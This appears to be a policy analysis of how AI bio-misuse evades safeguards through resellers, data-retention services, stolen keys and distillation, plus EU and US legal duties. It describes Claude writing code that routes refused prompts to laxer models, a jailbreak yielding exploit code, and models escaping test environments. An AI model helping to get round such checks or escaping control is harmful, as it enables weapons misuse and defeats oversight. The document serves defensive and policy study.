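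Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform routed its traffic through American servers to hide where its users were. It reached Claude through a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid what the users asked. Anthropic's wording suggests that this request took another route. The platform's developers also used accounts outside the ZDR service, getting them from resellers or setting them up under false identities. Investigators would have had much less evidence if the request had gone through the ZDR service.

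Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions under new names to develop the platform, and its users were still reaching Claude through what Anthropic calls "ZDR partners". Those partners were probably best placed to cut the users off, since they stood between the platform and Anthropic. Anthropic does not name them or explain what they did.

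The operator also changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models from other companies. It added an automated test that submitted prompts Claude normally refuses and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code after the operator presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic's classifier had worked, but the researchers may well have got their answers from another developer's model.

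Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research that described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. That seems likely, but conversations with a chatbot cannot show whether anyone produced a more dangerous virus, or what they wanted it for.

In the second case, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Such knowledge could help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature, or help an attacker create them. The researcher connected through a rented American server and used an email provider that protects its users' identity. Labels on the genetic data suggested that the research group had physical samples of the virus.

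All of these exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are weaker models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis, and concludes that the researcher turned to weaker models because of the classifiers on its stronger ones. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't mention this researcher trying a stronger model, so price or habit could also explain the choice. Switching to a less protected model is especially easy through an aggregator, because a customer can do it by changing the model name in the request.

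In the third case, an intermediary concealed who was using the model. An account created with a random email address exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for a state-associated laboratory that studies orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. But knowledge of how these viruses disable the immune system would also help someone trying to preserve or strengthen that ability.

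Anthropic could ban the reseller, but only the reseller knew who its customers were. A safety identifier would probably have helped little, because the reseller was hiding from Anthropic.

The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifiers mostly let this work through, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic built them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons capable of mass harm, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds with medical uses.

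Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules. If the researchers had worked in a country where Anthropic sells Claude, the company would have faced a much harder decision about whether the science itself justified a ban. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the situation was "incredibly nuanced", as quoted in Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

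Anthropic concludes that developers can offer the strongest biological capabilities safely only if they vet users and retain some data to detect misuse. The toxin cases support the need for vetting fairly well, because nothing in the requests distinguished a drug developer from an attacker. But Anthropic already sold trusted access and had introduced its retention rule three months earlier, so it had a reason to choose cases that support both policies. Vetting by Anthropic alone would not have stopped the chikungunya platform, which sent its users' questions elsewhere.

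Google described a much blunter attempt that same week. According to Capital FM, someone asked Gemini for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. The request leaves little doubt about the person's aim, but it is not evidence that Gemini provided the guide or that the person could have followed it. Anthropic argues that such open requests usually come from less sophisticated people, because a capable attacker would hide the purpose.

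### Eleven months without classifiers

Developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic hires many of these people through outside vendors, so those vendors also help decide who can use its models.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, according to The Next Web. Vendors had vetted these people, but many had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

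When a classifier of this kind flags an exchange, the system normally blocks the answer and makes a record for staff to review. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both functions on these platforms. If it had turned off only the blocking, Anthropic's reviewers would have kept receiving flags from the platforms, and somebody might have asked why the answers were going through. With both off, the reviewers received no flags, just as they would have if 50,000 people had asked nothing dangerous.

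Developers could guard against this fairly easily by controlling blocking and logging with separate settings. They could also send a known forbidden prompt through every route each day and trigger an alarm if nothing blocks it. This test would be harder to run on another company's platform, where the developer would need a test account and some way to check that the host had recorded the flag.

Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its first Risk Report in February 2026. It still had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the period and look for harmful biology. The Next Web reports that Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the same breakdown:

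| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 378 | A random sample of 30 |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use.

This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. According to The Next Web, Anthropic named red-teaming in a footnote as a job that would have given an attacker access. An attacker in that job could have passed off questions about weapons as part of the work. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Someone who did read one might have mistaken it for a test.

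Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) explains Anthropic's reasoning that serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the contractors had about 133 million exchanges in total, an average of 2,660 each, which is enough for a long project split across short conversations. A search for harmful content would also be better at finding an openly dangerous question than a series of innocent-looking ones from the same person.

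Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar undiscovered problems. Those are sensible responses, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing mistake in such detail. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from Anthropic's rivals. They may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have kept them private.

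In a smaller incident on the same platforms, contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model, and gained unauthorised access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking misuse. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the flaw had already been open for several weeks.

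In both incidents, Anthropic owned the models, the classifiers and the settings, so it could repair everything without asking another company. Anthropic still took almost a year to find the larger gap. The incidents suggest that a developer's general assurance that its classifiers run everywhere is less reliable without regular tests of each route. They are not evidence that any cloud platform has made the same mistake.

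### How Fable 5 was withdrawn and restored

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The dispute that followed was about hacking rather than biology, but it is relevant here because a host had tested a developer's safeguards and the response involved every company that sold the model.

The Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

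The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

An order like this is especially hard to apply through intermediaries. A cloud company usually knows which business holds an account but not the nationality of each employee who uses it, and it knows even less about the users of an app that the business runs. Nobody in the chain routinely had the information the order required. A rule that limited certain biological work to vetted people would have the same problem unless the companies had vetted them in advance.

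The legal basis was not very transparent either. According to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, Reuters reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. The government did not publish the directive or explain what evidence it would need to issue another.

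*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some work that is probably harmless, so that getting slightly past them does not give access to anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got only into this safety margin.

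The US government evidently took the report more seriously, since it restricted the model within three days of release. Anthropic does not give Amazon's view of how severe the bypass was, so there is not enough evidence to call the episode a direct dispute between a developer and its host, even though Amazon's finding led to the suspension. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the finding being minor, although outsiders could check its comparison with other models if they had the prompts.

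Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also wrongly flags ordinary programming more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the government restricted the model, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

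On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the cloud restoration was under way.

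Anthropic does not explain why the cloud platforms came later. They may have needed time to install the new classifier, or the delay may have come more from routine launch work. The delay did not make this case less safe, because cloud customers had no access to Fable 5 while they waited. After most jailbreaks, however, the model would stay online. If the developer fixed its own API in one day and a cloud platform took a week, an attacker who noticed could keep using the jailbreak on the cloud platform for the other six days.

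### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale is meant to give developers, hosts and governments an agreed way to decide which findings need an urgent response. The version in Anthropic's June post scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
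|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

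The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Anthropic does not score Amazon's bypass in the post, but its tests of other models bear on the first criterion, capability gain. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, jailbreaking Fable 5 for that task adds almost no capability. The other three scores would depend on details of Amazon's technique that Anthropic did not publish.

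Much depends on how the scores are combined, but the post gives no rule for this. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. One biology jailbreak gives experts a great deal of help with a single dangerous task, but it takes weeks of skilled effort and nobody else knows about it. It might score 3, 1, 0 and 0. Another gives only information that a search engine would find, but it works immediately on dozens of tasks and is all over the internet. It might score 0, 3, 3 and 3. The totals are 4 and 9, although most biosecurity experts would probably worry more about the first jailbreak. A scale for biology might therefore need a rule that a high enough capability gain is urgent whatever the other scores are.

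Capability gain would also be harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. A security researcher can test an exploit by running it on a test computer, but nobody can responsibly build a pathogen to check whether a model's instructions were correct. Assessors would have to rely on expert judgement and safer substitute tasks, and they could reasonably disagree.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also creates a problem. If another company releases an equally capable model without biological safeguards, any jailbreak of Claude gives attackers less additional capability, because they can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic could reasonably treat the jailbreak as less urgent, but that would not justify governments relaxing, since the overall danger would have increased.

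The scale rates only how severe a finding is. Someone would still have to decide who must receive the report, how quickly each host must install the fix, and whether a host may keep selling the model in the meantime. In June, Amazon's finding reached the US government, which dealt with those questions by restricting the model everywhere.

### Stolen and resold access

Most users in the cases so far had at least opened an account somewhere, but others use accounts that belong to someone else. In early 2025, Microsoft announced legal action against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and had resold the access, along with tools for evading the safeguards. The case involved abusive images, not biology. As the host, Microsoft could investigate the accounts and go to court, but the customers whose credentials were stolen appeared in the records as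 the users.

Anthropic describes a similar theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion. The hackers took API keys for AI services while breaking into companies, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key would be particularly valuable if it belonged to a laboratory exempt from the biological classifiers.

The largest reported incidents involve distillation, training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of doing it secretly with Claude, through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to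 a second pool.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it had spread them evenly, each account would have sent fewer than six requests a day, about what an ordinary person might send. Anthropic would have found it very hard to connect a request for help with a pathogen to others from the same user, and the user would not have known that Claude was answering.

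Some of the intermediaries were collecting data for themselves. According to Anthropic, another Chinese developer, MiniMax, used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect the conversations for training. SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services. A legitimate biologist who used such a service to save money could therefore have had unpublished research copied and sold.

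Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusations rest largely on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. The claims about who was behind the traffic need more caution than the claim that large networks of false accounts exist. The latter claim also fits the biology cases. In the orthopoxvirus case, for example, Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies also used by an account farm it had already banned.

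Distillation, which means training a new model on a frontier model's answers, could also weaken biological safeguards, even if no one asks about biology. Anthropic's research suggests that the new model can gain dangerous capabilities from answers that contain little about the subject, because it learns to reason better in general. The new model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic tries to make copied answers less useful by summarising Claude's reasoning before sending a reply. According to rud.is, when Anthropic tested these defences by training models on the resulting transcripts, they clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

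Anthropic now tries to link resellers' accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a banned country. This should make it harder to run thousands of accounts. It would do less to stop someone using a stolen key, because the key's real owner could pass the check, or a single patient person with a convincing identity.

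### The cases compared

For each case, the table lists who could act and who did. Entries for parties that did not publish an account are inferences from those parties' positions in the chain.

| Case | Who noticed | Who could act | What the case cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya research platform | Anthropic, after a classifier block | Anthropic, its ZDR partners and the developers of the fallback models | That anyone made a more dangerous virus or meant harm |
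| Bird flu research | Anthropic | Anthropic | That classifiers caused the researcher to use weaker models |
| Orthopoxvirus grant through a reseller | Anthropic | Anthropic against the reseller; only the reseller against one customer | That the customer wanted more than a weakened virus |
| Two toxin projects | Anthropic | Anthropic | That the work was for weapons rather than medicines |
| Request for a weapons guide from Gemini | Google | Google | That the person could have made a weapon |
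| Human-feedback gap | Anthropic, after up to 11 months | Anthropic; vendors through better vetting | That nobody misused the models, or that hosts have similar gaps |
| Contractors' API key | An outside tipster | Anthropic and the vendors | That anyone used the access for biology |
| Fable 5 bypass | Amazon | Anthropic, the hosts and the US government | How a host would handle a biological jailbreak |
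| Stolen Azure OpenAI access | Microsoft | Microsoft and the customers whose credentials were stolen | That thieves seek biological help |
| Distillation through false accounts | Anthropic | Anthropic and the resellers | That the resulting models have helped anyone build a weapon |

No cloud platform, aggregator or application builder in these cases published an account of biological misuse that it had found itself. They may have found some and told only the developer or the police, which would be reasonable if publicity might help an attacker. Anthropic's unnamed partners helped it take down the chikungunya platform's relays, so some cooperation happens out of public view. But the platform's users kept reaching Claude through other partners, and there is no public record of whether those partners knew.

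## What European Union law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and these duties extend to biological misuse. Nearly all of them fall on the model's provider. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the provider is almost certainly Anthropic. AWS runs the model there and holds the customers' text, but hosting Claude does not by itself appear to give AWS any duties under these rules.

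The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

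A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and work inside many products. The Commission normally classes a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which includes serious harm to public health or security that can spread widely through the products built on it. The provider then has heavier duties. Its safeguards don't exempt it from them, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none.

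### Who counts as the provider

A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The company can be based anywhere. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and the Commission's examples include doing so through an API or a cloud computing service. A developer that offered its model in the EU only through Amazon Bedrock would therefore be a provider.

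None of the Commission's examples covers a cloud company that runs another company's model. The closest is a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository, in which case the developer is the provider. The comparison is imperfect because a repository mainly stores files, while AWS answers requests and bills for them. But AWS did not develop Claude and does not sell it under its own name, so it does not seem to meet the definition of a provider. A cloud company that sold someone else's model under its own brand would be a harder case, and the Commission stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

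Cloud companies are still providers of the models they develop themselves, so Amazon has provider duties for Nova and Google has them for Gemini. Different companies can therefore have the provider duties for two models offered on Bedrock, much as Amazon's voluntary safety framework covers Nova but not Claude.

A company that builds an exam-revision app with Claude does not thereby become Claude's provider. It may be the provider of an AI system, the finished product, which has separate rules. However, if a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU and another company sells a product containing the model there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. A small company could therefore be responsible for a frontier model that it cannot inspect. The guidelines do not address an aggregator that only forwards European requests to such a model.

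### What the provider must do about biological risk

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how a provider can do this. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, while PPC Land reported that Meta would not. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and may receive more requests for information.

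Signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for every model with systemic risk. They have to consider whether the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, acquire or use weapons of these kinds, or significantly increases the damage those people could do. They must then define measurable levels of risk, test the model against them and proceed only if the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. That margin must allow for the chance that someone bypasses or disables the safeguards.

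Under the Code, a signatory's safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks and suit the way the developer distributes the model. Examples include filters on inputs and outputs, refusal training, access for vetted users only, and tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk. These are only examples, so a signatory has no explicit duty to run a biological classifier, either on its own API or on every cloud platform that sells the model.

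The provider remains responsible for its model on each platform. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, sale and use, and the provider must manage its risks for that whole time. The Code counts use by other companies as use of the model, and lists the distribution strategy and the number of users among the possible sources of risk. If Anthropic's classifiers worked on its own API but failed on Bedrock, Anthropic would still be responsible for the failure. If the risk became unacceptable, Anthropic would have to repair the classifiers, find another adequate safeguard, or restrict or withdraw the model. The Code would not require AWS to help, so Anthropic would need to secure that help by contract.

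Regulators may know more than the public about how safeguards differ between platforms. When a signatory launches a model, it gives a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, while the public gets a summary at most. The report describes the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ, so it should explain the difference between Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It is less clear whether the same model behind different filters on two clouds counts as two versions.

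### What providers must tell other companies and learn from them

Providers must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, so that these companies can understand what the model can do and meet their own legal duties. If a company learns from the documentation that the model is very capable in virology, the Act's rules for models still do not require it to add a biological filter. A cloud company that only hosts the model may not be entitled to the documentation, since it is not clearly building an AI system.

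Providers also need information from the companies that host and use their models. Under the Code, signatories must keep monitoring a model after release. A signatory that offers its own product containing the model, as Anthropic does with its Claude app, must monitor the model there. It has more freedom with other companies' products, where it could collect feedback from end users, open an anonymous reporting channel, gather reports of usage policy violations, or analyse logs in a way that protects privacy.

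In the Code's preamble, signatories recognise the importance of working with licensees, downstream modifiers and companies that build products, possibly under agreements to share information. A cloud company that runs a model under licence would presumably be a licensee. But AWS makes no promise under the Code in its role as Claude's host, so it could decline to share what it knows about biology flags without breaching the Code.

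Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this kind of difficulty the many-hands problem. They argue that duties based on disclosure by providers do not adequately address responsibility split among several companies. Their subject is AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, but the criticism applies just as well to a chain of app, aggregator and cloud. They also find that malicious misuse receives relatively little attention in the Act itself, and that the Code is much more demanding.

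### When a provider must report an incident

Suppose someone uses Claude, through an app that runs on Bedrock, to make a toxin that kills a person. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to send the AI Office an initial report within ten days of becoming aware that Claude was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed would be enough to require a report. If the victim survived with serious injuries, Anthropic would have 15 days. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

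The ten-day deadline runs from the day Anthropic finds out, which could be long after the death. In this example, AWS holds the text of the conversation and the builder knows who the user is. Unless one of them connects the death to the model and tells Anthropic, the ten days never begin. Signatories must keep their documentation of incidents for at least five years, but this covers only the information they have gathered, and AWS might already have deleted the conversation under its 30-day limit.

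Samwald and colleagues warn that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident, and they ask signatories of the Code to set up ways in advance to track it. Signatories must also help modifiers, builders and users to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. The Code does not oblige those companies or people to use them.

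A blocked attempt to get help with a weapon would not normally be a serious incident, because the definition depends on actual harm. The Code would treat it at most as a near miss. If a near miss seriously undermines the case that a model's risk is acceptable, the signatory may have to revise its report on the model, but a near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. The five biology cases that Anthropic published in 2026 would probably not have required an incident report, since none included evidence that anyone was hurt.

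### When a customer who tunes a model becomes its provider

A downstream modifier is a party that changes a general-purpose model made by someone else, for instance by fine-tuning it. The European Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is computing use, so a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

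Suppose a developer trained a model with 5×10^26 operations. A third of that is about 1.7×10^26. A customer now tunes a model of this kind that has 100 billion parameters, or weights, on a billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Commission gives a standard approximation for the computing involved:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The customer's run takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^9, or 6 × 10^20, operations. The threshold is about 280,000 times higher. To reach it, the customer would need to train on about 280 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as the largest dataset in the Commission's worked examples.

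Customers often don't know how much computation was used to train a closed model. If they cannot reasonably find out or estimate the amount, the Commission instead uses a third of the 10^25 operations at which it presumes systemic risk.

| | Operations | Compared with the customer's run |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's tuning run | 6×10^20 | 1 |
| Threshold if the customer cannot estimate the original computing | 3.3×10^24 | About 5,600 times as much |
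| Threshold if the customer knows the original computing | 1.7×10^26 | About 280,000 times as much |

As a slightly odd result, a customer who knows less about this model faces a threshold 50 times lower. The tuning run is far below even that threshold. The formula is approximate, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, but an error of that size would not change this conclusion.

A run this small can still weaken a model's refusals, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, so the customer could remove an important biological safeguard without becoming the provider. A modifier that crossed the threshold for a model with systemic risk would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the changed model.

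It is much less clear who is responsible for a tuned copy below the threshold. If the original provider develops the model further, or someone else does so on its behalf, that work counts as part of the original model's lifecycle. When a customer tunes a model through an API, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the change. OpenAI keeps the weights on its own tuning service, so there is a good argument that it remains responsible for the tuned copies. On Bedrock, the customer chooses the training data and AWS hosts the tuned copy, so the developer may control neither. The developer should have made its safeguards robust to fine-tuning before release, but the guidelines don't settle who must test the tuned copy.

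### Why the Commission measures computing

The Commission chose the amount of computing used in training as its measure mainly because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. A great many companies modify models, and each has to work out whether the rules apply to it, so the Commission wanted conditions that were simple to check.

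It also says that a modification using a third of the original computing is expected to change the model significantly. The original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk, so it makes sense for the modifier to take over responsibility. Using a fraction instead of a fixed amount is meant to treat large and small models equally, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computing.

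These are decent reasons for using computing power to test whether someone has in effect made a new model, but weaker reasons for using it to test whether someone has made a model more dangerous. A company could use an enormous amount of computing power to teach a model Finnish grammar, and very little to teach it to stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capabilities and that few current modifications are likely to meet the criterion. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and may change it.

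An alternative is to measure the change directly by comparing the tuned copy with the original on biology questions. Extra duties could apply if the copy refused far fewer dangerous requests or had become much more capable. This would catch the small run in the example, but it would also require testing every tuned copy, including customer-service bots, and the results would depend heavily on the choice of questions. The host would probably have to run the tests, because most customers have no expertise in biological weapons. Some researchers would go further and regulate downstream developers directly.

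The Commission might not need a new law to move in this direction. It already asks whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and treats the one-third threshold only as an indication. It could argue that a customer who deliberately removed biological safeguards had made such a change, even with very little computing. But a customer who had relied on the published threshold would have a reasonable complaint.

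### Article 25 and high-risk systems

Article 25 of the Act also turns some downstream companies into providers, but it covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, and doesn't use the one-third threshold. A high-risk system is one used for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets into a university, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

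If the builder of the exam-revision app turned it into a tool for grading official exams, the builder could become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties on matters such as accuracy and human oversight of the grading. The builder would not become the provider of Claude, and Article 25 would not make it responsible for Claude's biological safeguards. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

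### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate unreleased models.

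The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a preliminary step that could lead to formal investigations.

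The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters that officials were still analysing the earlier replies and described investigations only as a possible next step. Reports by several outlets in October that the Commission was already investigating the two companies therefore seem to have been premature. The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal proceeding or a fine under these rules since November.

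Virkkunen also said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. These incidents involved hacking. An attempt to misuse a model for biology through an aggregator could be even harder to notice, because it need not damage a computer.

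Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still being tested (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The answer could matter for biological safeguards too, because Anthropic's contractors spent almost a year using models without biological classifiers, and some people who rate or test models work with versions the public cannot yet buy.

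Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and Claude 3 Haiku, which make up most of the closed OpenAI and Anthropic models that customers can still fine-tune. GPT-5 came out a few days after the cut-off, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission sends its requests for information to the model's provider. It can ask Anthropic how Claude's safeguards work on Bedrock, but the article does not clearly let it ask AWS, the host. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect the infrastructure on which a model runs, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. If the final rules keep that power and it extends to other companies' servers, officials could check whether a biological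 classifier is running on a cloud platform.

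## What United States law and other governments have said

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models that, like the EU's, puts the duties on the company that trained the model. Suppose again that Anthropic trains a Claude model, AWS runs it on Bedrock, and a small company sells it inside an exam-revision app. Anthropic has duties under these laws, and the app's builder has none. AWS most likely has none for serving Claude, though some of the wording is loose enough that a regulator could argue otherwise.

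California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages starting the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

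### Who counts as a developer

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

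To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. AWS does that when it sells access to Claude, and the app's builder arguably does too. But nearly all the duties apply to frontier developers, and deploying a model does not make someone a frontier developer.

New York adopted the same definitions in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under that law. The firm includes in this group companies that reach a model through an API or a third-party service, so an aggregator would also be outside the law.

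### Cloud companies that train their own models

The word "only" matters in that reading because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models. If training one of Amazon's Nova models took more than 10^26 operations, Amazon is a large frontier developer.

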